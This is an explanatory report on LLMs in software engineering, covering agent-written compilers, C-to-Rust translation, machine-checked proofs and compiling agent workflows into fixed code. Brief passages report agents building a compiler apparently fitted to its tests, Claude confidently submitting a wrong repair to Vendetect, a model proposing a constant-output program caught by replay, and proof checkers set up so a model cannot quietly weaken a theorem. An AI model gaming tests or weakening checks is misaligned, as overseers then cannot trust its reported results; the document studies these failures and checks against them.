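Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, is more cautious. In August 2026 it announced funding for a translator, which for now is a three-year PhD project at the University of Bristol with no results yet. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) argues that rule-based translators follow the C too literally, and that models write convincing Rust for small examples but struggle with whole repositories. The project will use a model to translate the code, and conventional software to divide it up, check that the Rust behaves like the C and help repair mistakes. Two of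 Ubuntu's security programs will serve as test cases, but Canonical has not committed to using the results. Intel's libgit2 experiment suggests that size alone is no longer the obstacle. It is still difficult to show that the new program behaves like the old one, and Wallach considers that harder than the translation.

### A C compiler written by agents

In February 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust, although excellent deterministic compilers already exist. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how they worked with no internet access and almost no supervision. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with everyone else's and started again. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they had produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a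 bootable version of Linux for three families of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including one of GCC's own.

The project is also good evidence that models are improving. Carlini had given earlier models the same task. The first versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real-world program.

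Carlini worked mostly on the tests, because agents given a flawed test end up solving the wrong problem. When they reached the Linux kernel, all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files and had the new compiler handle the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files that the new compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down from there. The agents could work unattended partly because they had a trustworthy deterministic compiler to compare against, which would not be available for a program that nobody has written before.

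Carlini listed several shortcomings. The agents could not make the code that starts Linux on Intel-style processors small enough, so the compiler uses GCC for that part. The compiler's own assembler and linker were still buggy, and it produced slower programs with every optimisation turned on than GCC does with none.

Outsiders soon found more problems. On a fresh installation of two common versions of Linux, the compiler failed on the "hello world" program from its own instructions because it didn't look for some standard files in the right place. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that it compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without an error, but the compiled files would not link into a working kernel. It also compiled the database SQLite, which answered every query correctly but slowly. A benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with SQLite compiled by GCC without optimisation took two hours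 and six minutes, and one query ran 158,000 times slower. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satire with real measurements, found that programs from a standard set of benchmarks lost over 70% of their speed on average. One of them crashed every time on an Arm processor. The compiler also accepted code with mismatched types that GCC rightly rejects.

Wrong code matters more here than slow code. In a first round of fuzzing, the compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a similar generator. In Regehr's earlier test, GCC had miscompiled one program in a million. Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, called the project a milestone in *The Claude C Compiler*, but thought that the agents had built the compiler to pass tests and that it would not cope well with code the tests didn't cover.

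Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen until the compiler made a mistake, cut the offending program down to a few lines, and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, telling it only that GCC and LLVM were available for comparison. One of the bugs made the compiler treat −8 as negative in unsigned arithmetic, where it should wrap round to a very large number. After 11 repairs, the compiler handled about 200,000 YARPGen programs and then about 200,000 Csmith programs without producing wrong code. Codex went badly wrong once, when Regehr accidentally gave it a program with undefined behaviour, and Regehr discarded that repair.

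This counts against Lattner's prediction, at least for the part of C that the two generators cover. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was too closely fitted to its original tests to be repaired. Regehr was still unimpressed by the bugs, most of which were mistakes that someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully would make, and expects more of them in the parts of C that the generators don't cover. The compiler also has less room for bugs than GCC because it barely optimises, and most bugs in serious compilers are found in their optimisers.

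### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A run of 200,000 tests without a failure suggests, with 95% confidence, that the compiler gets fewer than one program in about 67,000 wrong. That figure holds only for programs like the ones the generator makes. The main objection to relying on tests is that an attacker can deliberately pick programs unlike those.

The faulty averaging function shows how much testing depends on which inputs are sampled. Ordinary tests miss its bug, but about half of all pairs of 32-bit numbers overflow, so testing random pairs from the full range will reveal it almost immediately. Random tests are very unlikely to find some other bugs. If a function fails for exactly one 64-bit value, a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting it, but an attacker with the source code may be able to find the value by reading the code.

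The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, disclosed in 2014, was another case of code using a message's length field without checking it. Normal clients sent the correct length, so the bug caused no visible problems. An attacker could send a much larger length, and the server would send back whatever was next to the message in its memory, including secrets.

Defenders of models will point out that people wrote Heartbleed, and the objection to models applies to any software without a proof. Models can also look for the awkward inputs. They already find security bugs in large numbers, and Intel had one, Claude Mythos Preview, write tests for 68 of the TRACTOR libraries with instructions to reach every branch of the code. It reached 91% of branches in the median library, for about $4. Translations guided by these tests were no worse than those guided by tests that experts had written. But reaching a branch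 once tests few of the values that can pass through it. The averaging function has no branches, so a single test with the numbers 2 and 4 covers it completely without checking any other values.

Safe Rust is a better defense against Heartbleed in particular. If neither a translation nor the libraries it uses contain `unsafe` code, a request with a false length cannot make the program read past the end of a buffer, whoever wrote it. The Rust compiler, a deterministic tool, thus gives the user of a model something close to a guarantee against this class of bug, but it does not prevent a missing permission check or a wrong sum. For those errors, the user has only a pass rate on chosen inputs. That is probably good enough for a report that only colleagues read, but much less so for the part of a web server that handles strangers' requests.

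### The Vendetect repair

Trail of Bits gives an example against models that their supporters could also use. The firm's program Vendetect compares two repositories and reports code copied from one to the other. It crashed when a developer ran it to check a suspected copy, so the developer asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, which in Python can exhaust the memory available for nested calls. It submitted a detailed report and a long rewrite of the function as a loop.

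The engineer who had written Vendetect reviewed the change and at first found the explanation plausible. The crash was gone, but the program's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. The original function had been fine, because its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The real cause was that the developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which macOS treats as the same name by default. Git, the program that manages such repositories, reported an error, and Vendetect passed it on with an alarming list of function calls. The engineer restored the original function and made the error message clearer.

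Trail of Bits uses this case to support its comparison of models with newcomers to a codebase, and the comparison seems right about the diagnosis. Claude confidently named the wrong cause, and the person who knew the program found the real one in minutes. Haldar could reply that the system worked despite an unreliable part, since the bad repair never reached users. The failing tests could have blocked it automatically, before anyone reviewed it. Trail of Bits is closer to Haldar here than the argument about compilers suggests, because it too says that models work best with clear specifications, thorough tests and experienced reviewers.

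The case supports Haldar's method more than Haldar's confidence in it. The developer checked whether the crash had gone away, and the bad repair passed that check. The unit tests caught the mistake because someone had already written them for the function Claude broke, and because the damage was total. If the new loop had missed only an occasional copied file, the output would have looked normal, and the tests might well have passed.

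## The case for letting a model write and a proof checker decide

A proof checker is much stricter than the tests that caught Claude's bad repair to Vendetect. It brings q, the chance in the earlier arithmetic that wrong work passes the check, close to zero for any mistake that breaks the specification. If q is that low, engineers don't have to choose between learned models and proofs. A model can write both the code and the proof, and nobody has to trust the model, because the checker, a small deterministic program, decides whether the proof is valid.

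Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker will reject the result and the model will have to try again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code without one, and imagines programmers no longer reading the code, just as they no longer read what compilers produce. Trail of Bits rejected the comparison with compilers because a model isn't guaranteed to preserve the meaning of its input. A proof provides that guarantee, at least for the properties that someone thought to specify.

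### One instruction, from the manual to a proof

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write a program that imitates a simple RISC-V processor. One of the processor's 47 instructions, JALR, is small enough to follow through the whole process. JALR jumps to another place in a program and records where to return. It adds an offset to the number in a source register, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0 to make the address even, and continues from there. It also stores the return address, the current address plus 4, in a destination register.

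One agent turns the manual's description into a plan, which lists the properties to prove:

- The destination register receives the current address plus 4.
- The new address is the source register plus the offset, with the last digit cleared.
- The new address is always even.
- Memory and all the other registers stay the same.

A coding agent then writes the function in Rocq's own language, and a proving agent states each property as a theorem and tries to prove it.

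Suppose the coding agent makes an easy mistake and stores the return address before it reads the source register. This works as long as the two registers are different, so most tests would pass. But a program may use the same register for both, and then JALR would read the return address it has just written. Write $R(s)$ for the number originally in register s, and $R[d \mapsto v]$ for the registers after v goes into register d. The proof about the new address would get stuck on something like

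$$R[d \mapsto \mathrm{pc}+4](s) = R(s),$$

where pc is the current address. Rocq reports that it still needs a proof of this equation, and the system sends the report back to the agents with the relevant code. The equation holds when s and d are different registers but usually fails when they are the same, so it points straight at the mistake. The coding agent can fix the function by reading the source register first, which is what the version that Rocq accepted does.

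The accepted proof that the new address is always even has four steps. It names the inputs, replaces the function with its definition, simplifies the expression until only the new address is left, and applies an earlier theorem that clearing the last digit always produces an even number. Rocq checks each step, so the proof holds for every machine state and every choice of registers and offset.

The agents finished all 47 instructions within 30 minutes, using about 21 million tokens, and no person looked at the code, the theorems or the proofs. They wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them theorems and proofs. An extraction tool turned the functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and another 88 lines of ordinary C++ handled input and output. The finished program passed all 265 tests the model had written. It also ran through 12 hours of fuzzing, with 98.2 million inputs, without crashing or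 hanging.

A fuzzer that looks for crashes won't detect an instruction that computes the wrong number, so the case for this program rests mainly on its theorems. The model wrote those too, and nobody checked them against the manual. Fang and Xiong also assume that the extraction tool works correctly, which is a substantial assumption because whole numbers in Rocq can be any size, while the C++ version stores them in 64 bits. An intermediate result too large for 64 bits would cause the same kind of error as in the faulty averaging function.

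Fang and Xiong repeated the experiment with Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver searches for proofs, and the agents ran out of time. When the solver failed to prove a theorem, it returned nothing useful, so the agents kept guessing at changes. One run with each tool is far from enough to rank them. Still, it makes sense that a model needs good error messages almost as much as a strict check.

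### Checking each translation

This division of labour is much older than language models. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which leaves the whole compiler unproved and has a validator check each compilation. CompCert uses the same division of labour to allocate registers.

A couple of years earlier, George Necula and Peter Lee had proposed proof-carrying code, for computers that receive programs from strangers. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys the receiver's rules, such as never touching memory outside its own area. The receiver runs a small checker and doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but the sender does that, and the receiver can check it quickly.

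In the early systems, a compiler usually built the proof mechanically, using information about its own translation. A model has no such procedure and must search for a proof, but the receiver checks it in the same way.

Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, has applied the idea to translations written by models. In its *lf-lean* project, the task was to translate a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq to Lean. For each statement in the book, the company's software generates a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy, and the model has to supply a translation and a proof of that theorem. Theorem reported in February 2026 that all 1,276 statements had taken about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

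Part of the saving comes from not having to write a specification, because the original text determines it. Theorem thinks much ordinary programming on large projects is similar, since new features are often existing ones in a different form. That seems right for ports and rewrites, but when a feature has no predecessor, somebody still has to decide what the program should do.

### What proofs used to cost

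Kleppmann gives an economic explanation for why so little software has proofs. The main example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls what all other programs on a machine may do). As of 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle and 20 person-years of work, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C. CompCert's proofs were about eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

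If an expert costs $1,000 a day, proving a 10,000-line program correct at seL4's rate would cost about $5 million. That is only worth paying if the bugs it prevents would cost more, and for most software they wouldn't. Kleppmann adds that even when bugs are expensive, developers have little reason to pay for proofs because users bear most of the cost. Few people could do the work anyway, and Kleppmann guesses there are only a few hundred worldwide.

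Models make proofs easier to write, and they produce a great deal of code that people would have to review if it weren't verified. Kleppmann therefore predicted in December 2025 that formal verification would become a normal part of software engineering. The hard part would then be writing the specification, which still takes expertise but much less time than writing a proof.

At the time, a specialist still had to guide the models. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the author found Claude Code surprisingly good at proofs but had to act as its project manager. The prediction has since held up well. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks it is now hard to deny that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but also that people mean very different things when they call a program verified.

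Cryptography shows how quickly the supply of verified code can grow. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental library that LLMs wrote entirely in assembly language. It covers every algorithm that Python's `cryptography` package uses, on six families of processors. Proofs in Lean show that each routine computes the right result and that its running time does not reveal secrets. Project Everest spent nine years on a smaller set of algorithms, though it also had to invent many of the methods. Trail of Bits wanted models only to connect verified components, but models can now write some of those components too. The advice to use verified components where they exist therefore applies to more software than it did in 2025.

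### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Most existing software has no written specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way around this that the company developed with Theorem. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the C compiler experiment, co-wrote the paper.

They started from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library, and it fails if the library crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on open-source projects around the clock, with huge numbers of generated inputs. The person who wrote the test presumably believed that no input at all should make it fail. That belief is already a specification, and it only needs a formal statement. If P is the compiled test program, the theorem is roughly

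$$\forall x,\quad |x| < 64\ \mathrm{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; P(x) \text{ exits normally}.$$

A program that exits normally has not crashed, misused memory or failed an assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the test). Assertions can make the theorem much stronger. For example, if a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that it matches the original, the theorem also covers that match.

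Claude wrote proofs for 239 such tests in 123 libraries, and Rocq checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V processors, so a compiler bug can't undermine them, and nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for proofs.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. No one will ever read these proofs, but if Rocq's checker works, people only need to read the theorem and the model of the processor and of Linux.

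These proofs are much less ambitious than seL4's, which shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. A library that always returned the wrong answer but never crashed could satisfy most of Anthropic's theorems. But memory errors cause most serious vulnerabilities in C, and a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs under 64 MB. Ruling out memory errors on all the other inputs is a real gain for a parser that handles strangers' files.

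Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files. A proof about a patched library does not protect people still running the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with its trusted components and the specifications that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check them.

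The guarantee has other limits. It covers only single-threaded programs that contain all their own library code and have a fixed amount of memory, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. It applies only to the parts of a library that the test calls. The theorem is also about RISC-V machine code, which most phones and servers don't run.

Other groups have started verifying programs for common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit Intel-style processors, whose instructions are harder to model. For Arm processors, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the Signal messaging app. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them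 to read old messages.

The Signal project also shows how to divide the work between people and models. A person guides the agent that writes the specification. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and a proof counts only if Lean's checker accepts it for the specification that people approved, so a model can't weaken the theorem unnoticed. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. Reading those 26,000 lines is still a big job, but they are only about 1/250 the length of the proofs.

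### A Python interpreter with a proof

Anthropic also tried proving full correctness. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, and used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves.

Python has no official formal description. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that the manual covers normal use but omits many odd cases, and that in practice Python is whatever CPython, the standard interpreter, does. A proof can show that the new interpreter matches the formal description, but the description itself has to be checked against CPython.

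Anthropic therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time and differed on about 850 programs, all of them known edge cases, according to OpenNET. That is a very good result for a description of a language nobody had defined exactly, but it is still statistical evidence from randomly generated programs, which advocates of testing already had. The proof reduced what needs testing from the whole interpreter to the description of Python.

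### Bugs that turned up during proofs

Advocates of this approach also find a proof attempt useful before it is complete. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has compared ordinary code review by models with attempts to prove the same designs correct.

Monad gets its speed by agreeing on the order of transactions first and running them about three blocks later, so it accepts each one based on an out-of-date balance. If the sender has spent the money by then and can't pay the fee, the whole chain can halt. To prevent this, Monad reserves up to 10 coins in each account for fees, with a few exceptions. Category Labs wanted to prove that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. Proving this by hand for a model of the design took four person-weeks in July 2025. Category Labs thinks agents could now do more than 95% of the work and cut the time to less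 than a week.

One proposed change would have let users choose how much to reserve. It had a subtle bug. For a few blocks after a user raised the amount, the chain could accept transactions that the user could not pay for. Category Labs found the bug during formal verification, and then tried several models on the design document:

| Date (2026) | Model | Task | Found the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
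| January | GPT-5.2 | Prove a design of its own, then look for a counterexample to the original | Yes |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Review | Yes |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Review | No |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempt a proof | Yes |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review | No, and reported false bugs |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review with an old proof of a different design | Yes |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review | Yes |

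Opus 4.6 and Gemini needed a proof to find the bug. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 did not, so part of the advantage of using proofs may disappear as models improve. But Opus 4.8 still missed other bugs, including one in the C++ code that had already crashed a machine on Monad's test network. Repeated reviews did not find it. Category Labs then gave the model a formal specification of the function and asked it to sketch a proof, but the proof it produced was false. It found the bug when asked explicitly for a counterexample.

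Category Labs found another bug while proving facts about the C++ code itself. The code stored two blocks of data side by side and used a pointer to the first to read the second. C++ leaves the behaviour of such a read undefined, even though it looks harmless. Category Labs wrote a small program with a similar mistake and compiled it with GCC, which gave no warning. The program overwrote the number 123 with 0 and then returned 123, because the compiler had assumed that the write could not reach that number. Opus 4.8 had missed the original mistake even with a hint to look for undefined behaviour.

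These trials are persuasive examples but a weak comparison, because there are only a handful of them, as Category Labs acknowledges. They also concentrate on bugs the company already knew about, mostly from its own proofs, which favours proofs. When Claude reviewed the C++ file, it found a real bug in a function that nobody had tried to prove correct. More elaborate methods do not always find more bugs, either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find bugs in which software breaks its own implicit rules, and the simplest methods worked best.

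There is better evidence that formal work finds many bugs than that it beats review. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython into Lean, line by line. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November 2026 they had completed 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Andrews and Zhang think this works because a proof checker forces the author to say what happens in every odd case.

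Finding bugs achieves less than showing that none are left. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. Either can be wrong. Software can also fail in a part the proof never covered, as happened with lean-zip, the compression program in *who watches the watchers*.

### When no proof turns up

A valid proof shows that a program meets its specification, but when the search for a proof fails, either the program is wrong or the model may not be good enough at proofs. The faulty version of JALR left Rocq with an equation that was sometimes false. Rocq would also have reported an unfinished proof if the agent had written the correct function but forgotten the theorem about even numbers, even though the statement left to prove would have been true. In Kodetzki's experiment, KeY also could not verify some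 of the correct code that the models wrote.

How much a failure reveals depends on how good the prover is. Suppose a program has a bug with probability b, and the model manages to prove a correct program with probability s. If no proof turns up, the probability of a bug is

$$\frac{b}{b+(1-b)(1-s)}.$$

If a program has a 5% chance of containing a bug and the model can verify only half of all correct programs, a failed proof attempt raises that chance to just 9.5%. If the model can verify 99% of them, a failed attempt raises it to 84%. The objection that a failed proof is weak evidence of a bug is therefore strong against weak provers and gets weaker as models improve. It will never disappear, because no method can prove or refute every claim about every program.

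It also helps to look for a counterexample. Category Labs found that agents could spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. The company now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design and asks again before requesting a proof. Fang and Xiong built a similar step into their system. After several failed repairs, the proving agent stops adjusting the proof and compares the theorem and the code with the original requirement. If they look right, it starts a new proof from scratch. If that fails too, it gives the unfinished goal to a person.

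A search for counterexamples that finds nothing is also informative. In the example with the weaker prover, suppose the search would find nine out of ten bugs. If it finds none, the chance of a bug drops from 9.5% to about 1%. But this is the same kind of evidence that testing provides, and it has the same weakness when an attacker picks the inputs.

Someone then has to decide what to do with code that is probably right but has no proof. A compiler that checks its own optimisations can simply keep the slower version, and a team replacing an old parser can keep the old one for a while. A new program may have no fallback, so the team must wait, accept the tests in place of a proof, or rewrite the code so that it is easier to prove. Rewriting can also improve the program. While working on its proofs, Category Labs came up with simpler rules for Monad's reserve, which would allow more transactions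 and need less than half as much Rocq. It has not adopted them, partly because the idea came after the security audits for Monad's launch.

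## The case for using a model once and then running fixed code

Much of the work that companies now give to LLM agents, such as sorting support tickets and reading invoices, can never be proved correct, because nobody can say exactly what a correct result would be. The agent calls a model after every step to decide what to do next. A company with a million invoices therefore pays for much the same decisions a million times, and the agent may treat two identical invoices differently.

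Some engineers would use the model to help write the workflow, then remove it from the control flow. Once tools and people have checked the result, ordinary code determines the order of the steps, including loops and branches. This code hasn't been proven correct, but it takes the same path whenever it gets the same data. A team can test it before release, and an auditor can read it afterwards.

### How Compiled AI builds a workflow

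Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, describe a complete pipeline of this kind:

1. A person writes a specification of the workflow in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. It lists the inputs, the steps and the rules.
2. Ordinary software picks templates and modules that already work, such as a template for processing files in batches or a module for connecting to a database. It also adds standing instructions, for example on American medical privacy law.
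3. The model fills the gap in the template with 20 to 50 lines of code for this particular job.
4. The code goes through four validation stages. A security scan looks for dangerous patterns, such as passwords in the code. A syntax stage parses the code and checks its types. An execution stage runs it on sample inputs in a sandbox, where it can do no harm. An accuracy stage compares its outputs with answers known to be right.
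5. If a stage fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again. XY-Corp's *Compiled AI*, the project's code repository, sets a limit of five attempts. Code that passes goes into service and stays as it is.

Some steps need a model at run time because they involve understanding text. The compiled code may call a model for such a step, but only at a fixed point, with a fixed prompt and answer format. The model's answer can affect which branch the code takes, but it can't add a branch.

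The accuracy stage provides the strongest reason to trust the result, because code can pass the other three stages and still compute the wrong thing. But it is an ordinary test, and someone has to prepare the correct answers it checks against. In a trial, the security stage missed five of 20 vulnerable code samples, though it raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones.

### Four facts from a medical chart

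The paper's main example is a request for an insurer to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and weight loss. The patient's chart is free text, which fixed rules read badly, so the workflow has a model extract four facts from it:

- whether the patient has a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes;
- the latest A1C, a measure of blood sugar;
- the body mass index (BMI);
- whether the treatments that the insurer wants patients to try first have failed.

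Fixed rules then make the decision. If D means that the patient has the diagnosis, B is the BMI and F means that the earlier treatments have failed, the rule is

$$\text{approve} \iff D \lor (B \ge 30 \land F).$$

If a patient complains about a refusal, the insurer can find the line of code that produced it. But the code relies on what the model extracted. If the model mistakes a family history of diabetes for a diagnosis, the code will approve the drug.

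Range checks catch some of these mistakes. The published code sends a case to a person if the A1C is not between 3 and 20. The specification asked instead for a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, which the code omits. If the model misread a BMI of 31 as 3.1, a patient who qualified through weight could be refused when a person should have looked at the chart. This omission in the paper's own showcase suggests that somebody needs to compare compiled workflows with their descriptions.

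### When one generation pays for itself

Generating the code costs tokens once, while asking a model directly costs tokens on every call. Let G be the number of tokens for generation, r the number that a direct model uses per call, and c the number that the compiled workflow still uses per call. The two approaches have used equally many tokens after

$$n^* = \frac{G}{r-c}$$

calls.

Trooskens and colleagues measured this on 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In each task, the model must choose the right function for a request in English and fill in the arguments. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, produced correct code for 384 tasks, or 96%. The other 16 programs ran without errors but gave wrong answers, and the accuracy stage caught them.

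Generation took 9,600 tokens. The compiled code then used none, while a direct model used 552 per call, so

$$n^* = \frac{9{,}600}{552-0} \approx 17.4.$$

After 17 calls, the direct model has used 9,384 tokens, slightly fewer than the compiled version, and after 18 it has used 9,936, slightly more. By 1,000 calls, it has used 552,000 tokens, 57 times as many as the compiled version.

The break-even point is sensitive to its assumptions. If each attempt at generation uses 9,600 tokens and a workflow needs all five attempts, break-even moves to 87 calls. If instead the compiled workflow still uses 500 tokens per call to interpret text, it moves to 185. The calculation also assumes that the same code can serve all those calls. The 400 tasks are separate requests, so they provide little evidence about whether code written for one customer's request would work with the next customer's wording.

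### Invoices and games

The second experiment used 5,680 invoices in many layouts, with many scanning errors. Trooskens and colleagues scored each method on key fields, such as the invoice number and total, and on line items (the individual goods or services listed).

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern rules, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Direct model | 80.0% | 74.5% |
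| Fixed code with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% |

The pattern rules did worst on amounts of money and customer names, getting about one in ten right. On key fields they trailed the direct model by 59.7 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the gap as 80 points. These invoices came from hundreds of suppliers, and rules written for a single supplier's layout would probably do much better.

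So the model was still needed to read the invoices. Adding fixed code around it made no difference to the key fields but helped with the line items. With the fixed code, the median invoice took 2.7 seconds, compared with the 6.3 seconds reported for the direct model. But about one in ten invoices needed retries, the slowest took three minutes, and the mean was 10.3 seconds.

Games with exact rules are at the other extreme, because a program can play them without a model. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, wrote a Python program for each of 16 one-player games, including blackjack and the number puzzle 2048. The model revised each program up to 256 times, using reports of illegal moves and final scores. The finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, earned 0.844 when it chose every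 move itself with a high level of reasoning.

That result is closer to a draw than a win, since GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the programs did better in three, and eight were ties. But the programs cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 trials cost about $640. Lou and colleagues did not test two-player games, where a program also has to reason about its opponent. The method also depends on an environment that reliably reports whether a move was legal and how well the game went. Invoices have no such environment, so somebody has to supply the right answers.

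### Compiling what an agent already does

Compiled AI needs a written specification, whereas *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) starts from recordings of an agent at work. It looks for a small program that gives the same answers as the agent, and keeps the program only if it passes a replay of the recorded inputs. While the program is in use, a guard compares the wording of each new input with that of the recorded inputs and sends unfamiliar ones to the agent instead. *AUTO* records the agent's new answers and uses them the next time it compiles.

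This can only work if agents repeat themselves, so Jaber and Jaber measured how often they do. They recorded 560 steps by an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, with every input occurring at least twice. They counted a step as repeatable if all runs on the same input produced exactly the same output without an error, and 87.1% of the steps met this standard.

Repeatability varied a lot with the type of work. Sorting tickets, extracting fields and applying a routing policy were all 100% repeatable, while setting a ticket's priority was 92.5% repeatable and writing a summary only 17.5%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of work. Summaries made up one step in seven, and if they had made up half, the overall figure would have been about 58%. Two matching runs are also fairly weak evidence of repeatability, because a model that gives its usual answer nine times out of ten will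 produce matching answers in at least 81% of pairs.

AUTO could not compile the field extractor, even though its output was fully repeatable, because the output was a structured record and none of AUTO's methods could build one. When a model proposed a program that always returned the same constant, AUTO caught it in the replay. AUTO also rejected its own program for writing summaries, because another model judged only 17 of 40 summaries equivalent to the agent's, and the test required 80%. These refusals count in AUTO's favour, because it left the work with the agent instead of putting a bad program into service.

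The guard was less dependable. Jaber and Jaber tested it on a stream of 300 support tickets in which new kinds of ticket appeared at three planned points. With a loose guard, the compiled program answered 272 tickets and got 133 (48.9%) wrong without reporting any error. It labelled security problems as bugs 32 times. A stricter guard reduced the share of wrong answers to 28.4%. But a general-purpose model then answered the unfamiliar tickets with labels that the workflow didn't allow, so AUTO did not learn from its answers.

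In a third trial, the original agent answered the unfamiliar tickets. Every AUTO recompilation succeeded, and the whole stream cost 0.28 cents, compared with an estimated 1.77 cents for using the agent throughout. On inputs AUTO had already recorded, the program's answers matched the agent's 96.9% of the time. Yet 53.8% of the program's answers across the stream were wrong, mainly because the agent had only three of the six labels. Some of the 48.9% in the first trial may have the same cause.

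Repeatable behaviour is therefore not necessarily correct. The replay compares the program with the agent, so it can't detect a mistake that both make. Anyone who compiles an agent first needs to check the agent against correct answers from another source.

Both papers come from companies with an interest in the approach. Most of the people behind *Compiled AI* work at XY.AI Labs, and Jaber and Jaber are at RightNow AI. AUTO's tests are also small and artificial, with only 56 different texts among the 300 tickets. Still, the company behind AUTO reported the most damaging numbers about it.

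### Moving work between agents and code at Azure

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar system that Microsoft uses daily to handle tens of thousands of incidents a month on the Azure cloud network. A new kind of incident goes to an agent, which may investigate freely but needs a person's approval to change anything.

By default, a procedure needs at least ten successful runs before it can become a fixed sequence of steps. At least 90% of runs must have taken the same actions, and none may have violated a safety rule. The model then only interprets or classifies information within particular steps. After 50 successful runs in this form, if the model's classifications are at least 99% consistent, rules can replace the model altogether once a person has reviewed them.

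Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% used a model only within fixed steps, and agents handled the remaining 25%. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total bill fell by roughly 40% or more. This was not a controlled comparison, and cheaper models could account for part of the saving.

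One fixed procedure broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The code reported that it couldn't read the new format, so the system gave that step back to a model. After a series of clean runs, fixed code took over again. The system could recover because the code reported the failure. AUTO's ticket sorter, by contrast, always returned some label, so its output didn't show that the tickets had changed. Fixed code is much safer for jobs where an unexpected input causes an error than for jobs where it causes a plausible wrong answer.

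### Keeping a model inside the steps

In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an expert at the Chinese technology company Alibaba writes the workflow as ordinary code, often starting from a model's draft. By design, the code still calls a model within certain steps, but the code always determines which step runs next.

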